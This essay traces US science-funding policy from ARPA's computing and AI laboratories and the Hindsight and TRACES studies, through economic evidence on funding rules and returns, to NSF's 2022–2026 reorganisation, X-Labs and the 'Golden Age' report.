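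### ARPA's computing and AI laboratories

ARPA's computing programme shows how broad military support could be and how it narrowed. In 1962 the agency hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had become interested in computers, to run it. Most users then handed a stack of punched cards to an operator and waited hours for the result. Licklider wanted people to work with a computer directly, and because computers were expensive, many users would have to share each one. This was useful to the Pentagon because commanders needed to get information from computers quickly.

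Licklider looked for a few strong groups and gave each of them enough money to build a laboratory. The largest was Project MAC at MIT, which began in 1963 with about $2 million. It included the artificial intelligence group that Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy had started, where researchers tried to write programs that could reason, see or use language. By then McCarthy had moved to Stanford, and ARPA funded his laboratory there as well as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's group in Pittsburgh. A programme manager selected these groups without having a panel of outside scientists rank them against their rivals, and the researchers were largely free to decide what to work on.

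ONR had spread its money over hundreds of projects in the late 1940s. ARPA's more concentrated funding made more sense for computing, where a group needed an expensive machine and several years of programming before it could test its main ideas. A typical NSF grant would not have paid for that. But a young researcher outside the favoured laboratories had little chance of getting equipment as good, however promising the research.

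Pressure for military results came from inside ARPA before it came from Congress. The agency's director told a House committee that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, and had tried to redirect those that would not make a large military difference. The Mansfield Amendment then required them to document each project's military relevance. ARPA asked for at least one possible military application per project, and all of its projects met that standard.

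GAO questioned a project at two universities to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists, on which ARPA planned to spend nearly $9.6 million in all. The tools would have been useful for both civilian and military research, and GAO pointed out that in 1968 Congress had told NSF to support such work. ARPA kept the project. In computing, at least at first, the amendment seems to have changed what programme managers wrote more than what they funded.

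The AI laboratories came under more pressure later. In 1971 ARPA started a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and few errors. A group at Carnegie Mellon University met the target in 1976, but the agency, by then called DARPA, did not fund a full successor programme. George Heilmeier, who became its director in 1975, asked researchers what they were trying to do, who would care if they succeeded, how much it would cost and how anyone could check their progress. He also pressed the AI laboratories to work on military problems such as detecting submarines.

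The Mansfield Amendment probably contributed to these changes by giving any sceptical director a ready-made question to ask, but the dates suggest that it was not the only cause. ARPA's leaders had begun to tighten their demands before it passed, and Heilmeier arrived more than four years after Congress had relaxed it. Vietnam had also made the Pentagon's budgets harder to defend, and AI researchers had promised more than they could deliver.

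Heilmeier's questions were reasonable for an agency spending millions of dollars on a few laboratories. The speech programme also suggests that a clear target can lead to good research. The AI laboratories were vulnerable mainly because they relied heavily on one agency. When a new director wanted something else, the laboratories could apply to NSF, but its grants were too small to keep them running at that size.

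## Studies of which kind of funding pays, 1966–2026

By 1963 the American armed services had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since the war, and administrators were under pressure to explain what the money had bought. One suggestion was that the Pentagon could cut its own research and use research funded by NASA and NSF. In 1965 the Pentagon's research director ordered a study called Project Hindsight, which released preliminary results in 1966. NSF responded with its own study. The two reached opposite conclusions about basic research, largely because they counted different things. Economists have since produced better evidence, though most of it concerns narrower questions.

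### How Project Hindsight traced weapons back to research

The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), covers 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment. They include the Minuteman missile, two naval mines, a howitzer, a night-vision scope and a cargo aircraft. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers studied each one in roughly the same way:

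1. They compared it with an older system that did a similar job, and listed the science and technology that the older one had not used.
2. They asked the engineers who had used each advance where it came from. The answer was a document or a person.
3. They traced that source and asked the same thing, and went on until they reached whoever had the idea.
4. Each time somebody had had a new idea and tested it, they recorded an "event".

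The teams had about three months per system and did not look for events before 1945. They documented 710 events, and the project's director thought a more thorough search would have found two to three times as many.

More than 91 per cent of the events were applied research by NSF's own definition. About 61 per cent aimed to meet the needs of a specific system, and another 27 per cent a more general technological need. Chalmers Sherwin, the Pentagon official who oversaw the project, reported that only 0.3 per cent (about two of the 710 events) came from "undirected science", meaning science with no particular problem in view.

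The new weapons improved on the older ones through many small advances used together. *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science* by Sherwin and Isenson, reported that only 10 per cent of the innovations behind the new weapons existed when engineers designed the older ones.

The Pentagon had paid directly for about 85 per cent of the new knowledge. Industry and other federal agencies had spent at least $6 billion on science and technology in the same years, so Hindsight's staff reasoned that about 40 per cent of the useful knowledge should have come from them. They concluded that the department could not rely on others. But the 40 per cent estimate makes sense only if a dollar of research on television sets was as likely to help a missile as a dollar of research on missiles. The result does show that an agency with special needs has to pay for much of the research itself, but not that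 the Pentagon spent its money more efficiently than others did.

Hindsight has a more basic problem as a guide to spending, because the teams looked only at research that somebody had used. Suppose an agency spends $10 million on basic research and $90 million on applied research, and gets one useful result per million dollars from each. Tracing the useful results would credit applied research with 90 per cent of them, even though both kinds returned the same amount per dollar. To compare returns, the teams would have needed to know how much the Pentagon had spent on each kind, including the projects that led nowhere. The project was also supposed to produce an index of value against cost, but never did. One advance might go into many weapons, and each weapon improved through many advances, so nobody could say what any single piece of research was worth.

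Three of the less famous findings are more useful for designing a research agency.

- **Who had the ideas.** The people who needed a solution had usually defined the problem before the research began. But in 72 per cent of events the technical initiative came from the researchers. A mission agency can therefore choose the problem and still leave the answer to the scientists, much as ONR did.
- **Who the experts missed.** A significant number of the important scientific contributions came from people whose peers disagreed with their approach. They left the group and found money elsewhere. The report drew the same lesson as Emanuel Piore, that every field needs several funders.
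- **Where universities succeeded.** About three-quarters of the events credited to universities came from attached laboratories with a practical purpose, such as Caltech's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, or from other programmes with a clear mission. Ordinary departments contributed much less.

Hindsight's staff qualified their findings in ways that readers who wanted to cut basic research had little reason to repeat. They wrote that nobody could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids, and that their findings did not measure the value of the whole stock of knowledge. They thought undirected science mostly reached engineers through textbooks, handbooks and university courses, so an engineer who used Maxwell's equations would not recall them as a research event. Sherwin accepted that undirected science might well prove valuable over 50 years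 or more.

### NSF's reply and the opposite answer

NSF commissioned the Illinois Institute of Technology to trace five civilian innovations. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (which early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules).

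| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems, many of them successors to older ones | Five major civilian innovations |
| Period | From 1945 until well into each system's development | From as early as the 1850s until each innovation was introduced |
| Basic research meant | Work with no link to an identifiable practical problem | Work done for knowledge, without special regard for its application |
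| Share of events from basic research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The usual explanation for the difference is that TRACES looked further back. In its five cases, 70 per cent of the basic research events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. A study that covers a shorter period therefore misses a larger share of the basic research than of the mission-oriented research.

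If 70 of 100 TRACES events were basic research, a 20-year window would leave 21 of those 70 on the same figures. It would also leave at least 19 of the other 30, if they all followed the pattern of mission-oriented research, and at most all 30. Basic research would then account for between 41 and 53 per cent of the remaining events. So the shorter window explains a fall from 70 per cent to around half, but not a fall to 0.3 per cent.

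The choice of cases explains some of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES. A new version of a missile mostly needs better materials, fuel and electronics, and its designers already know that missiles work. The first electron microscope depended on fairly recent physics. Hindsight also counted work done after a weapon's development had begun, which made up 60 per cent of the events behind the second Minuteman. TRACES left out improvements made after an innovation was introduced, and most of those probably came from applied work.

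Hindsight and TRACES also defined their categories so differently that they could have disagreed even about the same invention. A physicist might study how crystals respond to magnetic fields, paid by an agency that wants better electronics but has no particular device in mind. Hindsight would count this as directed research because an identifiable practical problem was behind it. TRACES called research mission-oriented only if it was done for a specific application, so the same work could count as non-mission research. The teams for the five innovations also classified their events separately, without detailed common rules.

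One defence of Hindsight's window is that, for many of the weapons, the teams found fewer events the further back they looked. If older science had been the main source, one might expect the number to rise as they approached 1945. I don't think this settles much. The decline could reflect how the teams searched as much as how weapons developed, since people forget, documents disappear, and the most useful old results become textbook knowledge that no one thinks to cite.

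A few later studies have used the same method. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew on studies of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. All four had reached production, so this work too can explain how successful weapons were developed but not how often similar research fails.

### Stokes's objection to the line between basic and applied

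Hindsight and TRACES both sorted research by whether it had a practical aim. Donald Stokes, the political scientist who had criticised Bush's account of how science leads to technology, argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that this confuses whether the researcher seeks basic understanding with whether practical use influenced the choice of subject.

| | Practical use did not guide the choice | Practical use guided the choice |
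|---|---|---|
| **Seeks basic understanding** | Pure basic research, such as Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Use-inspired basic research, such as Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| **Does not seek basic understanding** | Careful study of particular facts, such as the markings of birds | Pure applied research, such as Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

Pasteur studied fermentation partly because brewers and distillers had trouble with it, and he helped found microbiology. A single line from basic to applied research would place him somewhere in the middle, because it treats more interest in use as less interest in understanding. Stokes's table rates the two interests separately, so Pasteur can rank high on both.

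The table makes better sense of Hindsight's own evidence. Its staff identified four sets of scientific work that many of the weapons relied on: information and filter theory, parts for inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding engineers back. It belongs largely in Pasteur's quadrant, and both NSF and the Pentagon could have claimed it as a success.

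Stokes's scheme is harder to apply to funders, because a researcher and a funder can have different motives, as they often did at ONR. The same project then belongs in one box according to the Navy's motives and in another according to the physicist's, and anyone classifying it has to decide whose motives to use.

### The wartime contracts and when to copy them

OSRD offers an unusual chance to study the effects of a large burst of mission funding. Its money was very concentrated. Gross and Sampat calculate that ten universities received more than 61 per cent of its research money, and MIT alone received 23 per cent. Ten states received about 94 per cent of the money for weapons research.

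In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the same two economists used this unevenness to study the long-run effects. They linked OSRD's contracts to patents and compared places and technologies that had received a lot of wartime research with those that had received little. Patenting grew faster in the heavily funded ones, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s. The heavily funded places also gained more high-technology firms and jobs. American invention as a whole shifted towards the subjects OSRD had supported.

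The study bears mainly on who chooses the problems and projects. Officials with an urgent practical purpose chose both, and civilian technology benefited for decades. But OSRD had favoured places that already had strong departments, and some of them later received Cold War contracts, which may partly explain why the wartime advantage lasted. The study compares places with and without OSRD money, so it cannot show what would have happened if the same universities had received the same amount as grants for basic research.

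In their paper on the wartime model, Gross and Sampat argue that a government should copy OSRD mainly in a crisis. They define a crisis as an urgent problem whose losses may spiral out of control if nobody contains it quickly. Some unusual practices then become worth their drawbacks.

One is to pursue several methods at once. In 1942 OSRD and its partners were working on five ways to make material for an atomic bomb, two of which they soon dropped. The malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. During the war the Army relied on atabrine, a drug that had already been on sale before the war. The search also found chloroquine, but it became an important treatment only after the war. An army losing whole divisions to malaria had good reason to try so many parallel efforts, but an ordinary research agency would find them hard to justify.

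Parallel work can also discourage investment in the competing method. OSRD supported research on synthetic penicillin while companies were learning to produce natural penicillin from mould. Some companies were allegedly slow to build plants for the natural drug because a synthetic version might have made the plants worthless. The synthetic programme failed during the war. Production of natural penicillin reached nearly 650 billion units a month by June 1945, more than five times the figure a year earlier.

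Other useful practices were to work closely with users, share information between competing laboratories, and prepare for production before the research was finished. OSRD had a great advantage because the armed services wanted its results and could use them. Gross and Sampat think this makes OSRD a weaker model for climate change, where millions of private firms and households would have to adopt the technology. They still prefer it in some respects to the Manhattan Project as an analogy, because climate change, like the war, involves many research problems and many kinds of user.

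Covid-19 was a closer match. The American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, funded several candidates and built factories before anyone knew which would work. Gross and Sampat argue that the wider response would have benefited from a central agency that also covered treatments, tests and hospital practice. They note that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was slow to change direction, partly because it relied so heavily on peer review of proposals from individual researchers. This is a reasonable case for keeping an emergency mechanism ready, but much weaker evidence for running science this way in normal times, when research may have no obvious user and being wrong for a year does less harm.

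### Long awards, open competitions and programme managers

Some of the best later studies compare particular funding rules instead of whole agencies. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, is the best-known study of the length and terms of funding. It compares two ways of funding academic biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The NIH typically funds a specified project, with a shorter horizon and less tolerance for failure.

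The economists measured how the output of 73 scientists changed after the institute appointed them in the mid-1990s. They compared this with the change among 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those who most resembled the appointees. The institute's scientists published about 39 per cent more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also had about 35 per cent more flops (papers cited less than even their least successful earlier work), as one would expect if they were taking larger risks.

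The institute gave its scientists prestige and generous budgets as well as time, so the study cannot separate the effects of the three. The 73 scientists in the study were also already among the best in their fields. A funder that gave average researchers the same freedom might get more flops without the successes. The study is still useful evidence for Bush's belief in steady support, though a mission agency could offer such support too.

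A 2018 reform of the Air Force's small-business research programme provides a test of who should choose the problems. The programme had traditionally specified the technologies it wanted, but that year it began to hold some open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) compared firms that scored just high enough to win with firms that just missed. Firms this close to the cutoff should be similar on average, so later differences between them are probably due to the award.

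Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about five percentage points and made it more likely to patent and to win ordinary military contracts outside the programme. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these, but it did help a firm win more awards from the programme. The open competitions attracted younger firms and more newcomers to military work.

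Here a mission agency did better by letting outsiders suggest the problem while its own staff chose the winners. ONR found its early projects in a similar way. But the evidence comes from small companies and covers only a few years. Venture capital is also an odd measure of success for an air force, because a conventional award might produce a spare part that pilots badly need and investors don't care about.

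The case for programme managers rests on thinner evidence. Most of it comes from ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA that opened in 2009. Goldstein and Kearney found, in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018), that its programme directors often passed over proposals with higher average scores from outside reviewers. The directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. On a five-point scale, scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 5, 3 and 1. A panel that ranks by average treats the two proposals alike, but a manager looking for a breakthrough may reasonably prefer the second.

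It is less clear whether those choices led to better results. Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. The firms patented more than both rejected applicants and similar clean-energy companies. They also did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the similar companies. With only 25 firms, the study could easily have missed a real commercial benefit. It also measured the combined effect of everything ARPA-E did, including its money, advice and reputation, so the extra patents cannot all be attributed to the programme managers.

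The closest thing to a test of the effects of publication comes from the war. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the government had ordered inventors to keep secret. The orders kept sensitive technology out of view, but they also reduced later invention that built on it and made the technology harder to commercialise. Because the applications were mostly for finished inventions, the result may understate the harm of keeping basic findings secret. The study also does not measure what the enemy would have done with the information, which was the reason for the orders.

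### Returns to defence and civilian research

Other economists have tried to estimate the effect of public research on the whole economy. Governments often change research budgets for economic reasons, so it can be hard to tell cause from effect in a simple comparison. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens read the history of appropriations for five federal agencies since the Second World War. They picked out the large changes that had little to do with economic conditions at the time, such as the response to Sputnik, and examined how business productivity changed in the following years.

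Civilian research raised productivity, though only after a long delay. They put the return at between 150 and 300 per cent in 2023, and at between 140 and 210 per cent in a later version. The calculation depends on how strongly output responds to research:

return = (percentage rise in output from a 1 per cent rise in research capital) × (annual output ÷ research capital).

Research capital is the accumulated value of past research, less what has become obsolete. As an illustration, if a 1 per cent rise in this capital raises output by 0.12 per cent, and the capital is worth 7 per cent of annual output, the return is 0.12 ÷ 0.07, or about 170 per cent, so each extra dollar of research capital adds about $1.70 to output every year. The return is high partly because the government's stock of civilian research is small compared with the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens did not find a comparable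 effect for defence research.

The study mostly compares civilian missions with military hardware, so its result doesn't show that Bush was right and the Navy wrong. Most of the civilian money in the study belonged to NIH, NASA and the Department of Energy, which are all mission agencies, while NSF's share was small. Most defence money has gone on developing weapons. The study therefore bears on what a funder intends to use the research for, and hardly at all on whether scientists or officials should choose the projects.

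In *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) disputes the idea that the American government pays for basic research and companies then commercialise it. In the government's own laboratories, 74 per cent of the work is experimental development, 16 per cent applied research and less than 10 per cent basic research. Donovan adds that defence research tends to have little effect on long-term productivity growth. That is a fair reading of the American evidence on total spending, but it should not be applied to an office like ONR, whose basic research was a tiny part of those totals.

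Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen reached a more favourable conclusion about defence in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first circulated in 2019 and published in 2025. They used data on French firms and on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to test whether government research funding replaces private research or encourages more of it. Because a government may favour industries that are already growing, they relied on changes in defence budgets, which usually have military or political causes. If aerospace normally gets 40 per cent of a country's defence research funding and the total rises by $1 billion, they would predict an extra $400 million for aerospace, whatever the industry's prospects.

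Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to spend about 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research. Productivity also rose modestly. This need not contradict Fieldhouse and Mertens, because defence money may persuade aerospace firms to do more research without visibly affecting the productivity of the whole American economy. Much of what those firms discover may also be useful only to armed forces, and productivity statistics poorly reflect the value of a better fighter aircraft.

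In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to separate the effects of space-race spending from ordinary industrial growth. NASA's contracts increased manufacturing output and employment in space-related industries, but the gains were about as large as those expected from other kinds of government spending. Apollo achieved a very clear goal, but this evidently did not guarantee unusually large benefits outside the program.

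None of these studies compares agencies that answer to a president with agencies that answer to a board of scientists. Congress spent five years on that question, and people still have to argue it from principle and individual cases. A government could hardly test it by experiment, because it would need many similar agencies and would have to assign each one at random to a president or a board.

### Research that prevents harm

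Each of these studies measures something that research adds, such as a better weapon, a widely cited paper, a patent or higher output. But some research is worth paying for because of the harm it prevents. If engineers find a flaw in a dam and the owner repairs it, productivity statistics include the cost of the repair but not the flood damage it avoided.

Research to prevent a disaster is worth roughly the reduction in the disaster's probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Researchers can estimate that reduction when the harm is common. The Army knew how many soldiers had been catching malaria, so it could see cases fall sharply by 1944. The reduction is harder to estimate for rare disasters. If research cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of ten years without one rises only from about 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. An agency that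 funded this research and one that did not would probably both report ten years without an accident, although the first had halved the risk.

Good work can score badly on the usual measures. A study showing that a promising product is dangerous may reduce patents, investment and sales, at least for a while, so a programme manager judged on those outcomes would have reason not to fund it. Citations are a somewhat better measure, since other scientists can recognise an important warning, but even a much-cited warning doesn't prevent harm if the people responsible ignore it.

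This is a serious gap for fields such as nuclear safety, pandemic prevention and AI safety. Funders there have to rely on intermediate evidence, such as whether a test finds deliberately planted faults and whether operators change what they do when it finds a real one.

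## The National Science Foundation's turn towards missions and contracts, 2022–2026

NSF has been free to fund applied research since 1968, but in 2021 about 80 per cent of its research and education money still went to colleges and universities, mostly for projects that professors had proposed. Over the next five years it gained a technology directorate and a new type of award paid by milestone, abolished the divisions that had matched academic disciplines, and lost its governing board. Congress asked for the directorate, and the Trump administration made most of the other changes without new legislation.

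### The technology directorate and its budget

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, best known for its subsidies to semiconductor manufacturers, also authorised $81 billion for NSF over five years. Of this, $20 billion was for the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which NSF had set up that March, and $61 billion was for the rest of the agency. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. For fiscal 2026 the Act authorised $17.8 billion and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, about 49 per cent of the authorised amount. These figures come from Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a critique of TIP by a long-time advocate for NSF.

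Congress had authorised more money for NSF than it provided before. Widder's *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) describes a 2002 law that authorised an increase to $9.8 billion over five years, at the end of which NSF received $5.9 billion. After inflation, the 2026 appropriation almost exactly matched NSF's 2006 budget. Widder complains that each new law gave NSF duties it had to perform whether or not the money came.

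TIP began with programmes that NSF moved from elsewhere in the agency, such as its grants to small businesses. These programmes were worth $369 million in 2021. In 2023 Congress gave NSF about $1 billion more, and NSF put roughly half of it into TIP. The directorate then took a large cut in 2024, when NSF's whole budget fell. In 2026 Congress gave NSF's research account exactly what it received in 2024, so comparing the two years shows what the agency chose to move. The amounts marked "about" are estimates from Widder's percentages.

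| Part of the research account | 2024 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TIP | 618 | 901 | +46% |
| Six disciplinary directorates | about 5,400 | about 4,500 | −16% |
| Everything else | about 1,200 | about 1,800 | up by roughly half |
| Total | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 | 0% |

The six directorates cover biology, computing, engineering, the geosciences, mathematics and physical sciences, and the social sciences. Together they lost $860 million. Funding for the social sciences fell by 40 per cent, for biology by 27, for the geosciences by 22 and for engineering by 17. Congress had said that no directorate's funding should fall more than 5 per cent below its 2024 level, which would have limited the combined loss to about $270 million.

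Widder calls TIP a "subtraction" in his title, but his figures only partly support that. TIP's gain of $283 million accounts for a third of what the disciplines lost. Most of the rest went to polar programmes, administrative support and a budget line for agency-wide activities, which together grew about as fast as TIP. Even if TIP had stayed at its 2024 level and the difference had gone back to the disciplines, they would still have lost more than Congress intended.

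In June the magazine *Science* reported that NSF was cutting hundreds of core programmes by 20 to 30 per cent or more, months after Congress had passed the budget. According to Widder's summary of its reporting, NSF told programme officers in an internal memo to withdraw awards they had already recommended, and added, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs" (the scientists who lead the projects). By late June NSF had made about half as many awards as at the same point a year earlier. Ramzanali adds that the agency stalled in distributing money Congress had appropriated, and had terminated or frozen more than a thousand grants on ideological grounds.

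### X-Labs

Some NSF staff suspected that the missing money was meant for X-Labs, a new TIP programme that the 2026 appropriation did not mention. NSF announced the programme in May 2026, saying it would invest up to $1.5 billion over a decade in independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. The first two topics were scientific instruments and the parts that connect quantum computers. In September NSF added a third, AI for physical systems, and previewed two more.

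A team goes through up to three phases, which R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes:

1. Phase 0, due to start in December 2026, lasts nine months and pays up to $1.5 million. The team forms, plans its work and drafts milestones, a budget and rules for its inventions.
2. NSF decides which teams continue. In Phase 1 each receives $10 million to $50 million a year for 24 to 36 months, and its senior members work on the project full-time.
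3. After a second decision, Phase 2 repeats the terms of Phase 1.

A team that completed every phase would cost between about $40 million and $300 million, so the programme could fund between five and 36 such teams. Spread evenly over ten years, its $1.5 billion is $150 million a year, about 2 per cent of NSF's research account.

X-Labs probably does not account for most of the $860 million, because its expensive phases cannot begin until the second half of 2027, almost a year after fiscal 2026 ended. NSF may have been setting money aside for those phases, but it has not explained where the withheld funds were going.

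The terms of X-Labs matter more than its size. Its awards are "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the usual rules for grants and contracts. According to ExecutiveGov, NSF expects teams to make decisions "in days not weeks" and to control their own staffing, partnerships and intellectual property.

| Question | Ordinary NSF grant | X-Labs award |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problems? | Mostly researchers | NSF announces topics, and teams propose how to tackle them |
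| Who picks the projects? | Programme officers, after peer review | NSF, which decides again before each phase |
| On what terms? | Support for a proposed project, with few conditions | Payment by milestone, for up to six years and nine months |
| May researchers publish? | Yes | Yes, though NSF also wants technology that investors can take up |
| Will NSF use the results? | No | No |

NSF now chooses problems the way a mission agency does, but it does not use the results itself. It has to hope that private investors will take over a new quantum device, for example, so it lacks the best source of information about whether it chose the right problem.

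Payment by milestone is also stricter than the "best efforts" contract that ONR offered universities. Milestones suit a team building an instrument, because both sides can say in advance how well it should work. They are much less suited to research on a poorly understood subject, where the most valuable result may make the original plan pointless. The teams will draft their own milestones, which gives them a reason to choose easy ones. NSF can reject a weak plan, but as of its June webinar it had not yet written the criteria for doing so.

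### The reorganisation and the dismissal of the board

NSF's disciplinary directorates used to contain 37 divisions for subjects such as chemistry or astronomy, and scientists on temporary leave from universities held many senior jobs. Widder reports that NSF has replaced the divisions with sections and removed the visiting scientists from supervisory posts. NSF's leaders have also told staff that they will dissolve the social sciences directorate. Borrowing university scientists created conflicts of interest at NSF, as it had at ONR, so there was a case for limiting the practice.

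On 24 April 2026 the White House personnel office dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board by email. The board was due to meet in early May and was finishing a report on the state of American science, according to *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The board had already lost some influence. The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that the White House budget office had told NSF's leaders to keep their spending plans from the board. Victor McCrary, the board's former chair, confirmed this.

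The White House gave a constitutional reason a few days later. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court considered patent judges who made binding decisions without Senate confirmation. Congress had ended Senate confirmation for the board's members in 2012, and the White House argued that they might therefore lack authority to use the powers Congress had given the board. E&E News' *White House cites Supreme Court case to justify science purge* points out that the case did not involve NSF.

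The argument has some force, because the board has real power to approve major awards. But it poorly explains why everybody was dismissed, since replacements appointed under the 2012 rules would have the same defect. Only Congress can restore confirmation or rewrite the board's powers. In September the seats were still empty.

NSF also had no confirmed director. A Senate committee was due to vote on the president's nominee, the former health official Jim O'Neill, on 18 November, but the vote was called off that morning. SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican chairman was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science". Under the 1950 compromise, a director and a board were to share control, but by late 2026 an official "performing the duties" of the director was running the agency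 alone.

### "Science: A New Golden Age"

On 21 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent President Trump *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report meant to succeed Bush's. Kratsios agrees with Bush that government must support basic research and that national prosperity depends on it. But he rejects the linear model, which he says was a simplification even in 1945. He argues that discovery now moves back and forth between basic and applied work, and cites Donald Stokes on use-inspired basic research.

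Kratsios also argues that the government's role in science has shrunk. American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education together. They have also greatly increased their spending on basic research, which Bush thought private money would neglect. Yet NSF still organises itself by discipline and gives most of its money to professors who lead small university groups.

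Kratsios argues that this system has become slow, cautious and expensive. Researchers spend nearly half of their federally funded time on paperwork, and some grants take up to 20 months to arrive. Reviewers often contradict each other about the same proposal, and panels that decide by consensus tend to fund proposals that nobody dislikes. He also cites "Eroom's law", the finding that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about eighty-fold.

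Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. At that rate an eighty-fold fall takes about 57 years, so the figures describe the period up to about 2007. Progress may also have slowed because scientists made the easier discoveries first. Kratsios answers that people have often thought a field was exhausted just before it revived, as physics did with Max Planck's work. This is a good reason not to give up on a field, but it does not show that funding rules caused the slowdown.

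Kratsios proposes a wider choice of ways to fund research:

- Long awards would support a person instead of a project. His model is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives a scientist roughly $10 million over seven years.
- A "golden ticket" would let one reviewer rescue an unusual proposal that the rest of the panel would reject.
- Fast grants would shorten the wait. One private programme uses applications that take half an hour and decides within 48 hours.
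- Prizes would pay for a result when the goal is clear but the best route to it is not.
- Programme managers would have more discretion, as at DARPA, and X-Labs would take on problems too large for a university group.

Each science agency would also have a unit for metascience, the study of how science works and how best to fund it. The unit could give golden tickets to randomly chosen review panels and compare what they funded with what other panels funded. A companion memorandum gave agencies 90 days to submit plans to carry out the recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science* (2026). In October NSF announced an Office of Metascience.

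In the most contentious part of the report, Kratsios writes that scientists have used autonomy "as a shield against accountability", and that only bodies answerable to the political process can set priorities for public money. He thinks scientists should then be free to design and carry out the research. He attributes the need for political accountability to Bush, who accepted it but wanted the foundation's members to choose its director. Kratsios's view of who should set priorities is much closer to Harley Kilgore's and Harry Truman's than to Bush's.

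### The case for the changes and the case against them

The best argument for the new awards is that some useful research has had no source of funding. Mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain would take a permanent team of engineers several years. A professor with a standard health grant of about $250,000 a year cannot hire such a team, and a drug company has little reason to pay for a map that its competitors could use. The report's supporters can also cite the studies of the Hughes institute and of the Air Force's open competitions. Kratsios wants agencies to test such methods before relying on them, which would answer questions that economists have so far had to study using comparisons that arose by chance.

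Others agree that Bush's division of labour is out of date. *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group, calls for a new version of his report. It argues that companies now own the most advanced research tools, that AI is changing how scientists make discoveries, and that the United States has an equal competitor in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* (2026) calls the White House report "a serious reimagining" of how the country organises science. NSF still funds basic research, though. In August it announced $1.5 billion for foundational research, as much as it had promised X-Labs.

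Critics object partly to who benefits. Donovan (2026) states this objection in the title *OSTP Vision for Science is a Golden Age for Corporations*. Widder notes that 41 per cent of TIP's 2025 budget went to small businesses, as the law required, so a dollar moved to TIP is less likely to reach a university. Skinner, writing for an association that promotes regional technology development, describes the report as close to industrial policy. The growth of company research does not answer this objection in every field. Companies may pay for quantum computing, but few will pay for much of geology, ecology or sociology, and NSF heavily cut spending on those sciences.

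Another criticism is that the administration's actions contradict its report. Kratsios wants to give programme officers more discretion and to bring in talented outsiders for short periods, but NSF has told programme officers to withdraw awards, taken visiting scientists out of supervisory jobs and lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the report calls for open and reproducible science, while the White House budget office has proposed a rule that would require researchers to get approval before charging publication costs to a grant. The Federation also doubts that metascience units will have enough authority or money to change anything.

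The critics are more convincing about the administration's conduct than about the proposed funding methods. Golden tickets, long awards and programme managers would work under a board of scientists as well as under a director loyal to the president. NSF could adopt them without dismissing its board or withholding money from geologists. Its conduct in 2026 also does not show that a three-year grant to a professor is the best way to map a brain.

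### A proposal to split NSF

Ramzanali, a former White House science official, thinks Congress should divide NSF in two instead of trying to make one agency both independent and responsive. One part would be an ordinary agency that answers to the president and carries out the administration's priorities. The other would be a nonprofit chartered by Congress, insulated from daily politics and governed by a board that included eminent scientists.

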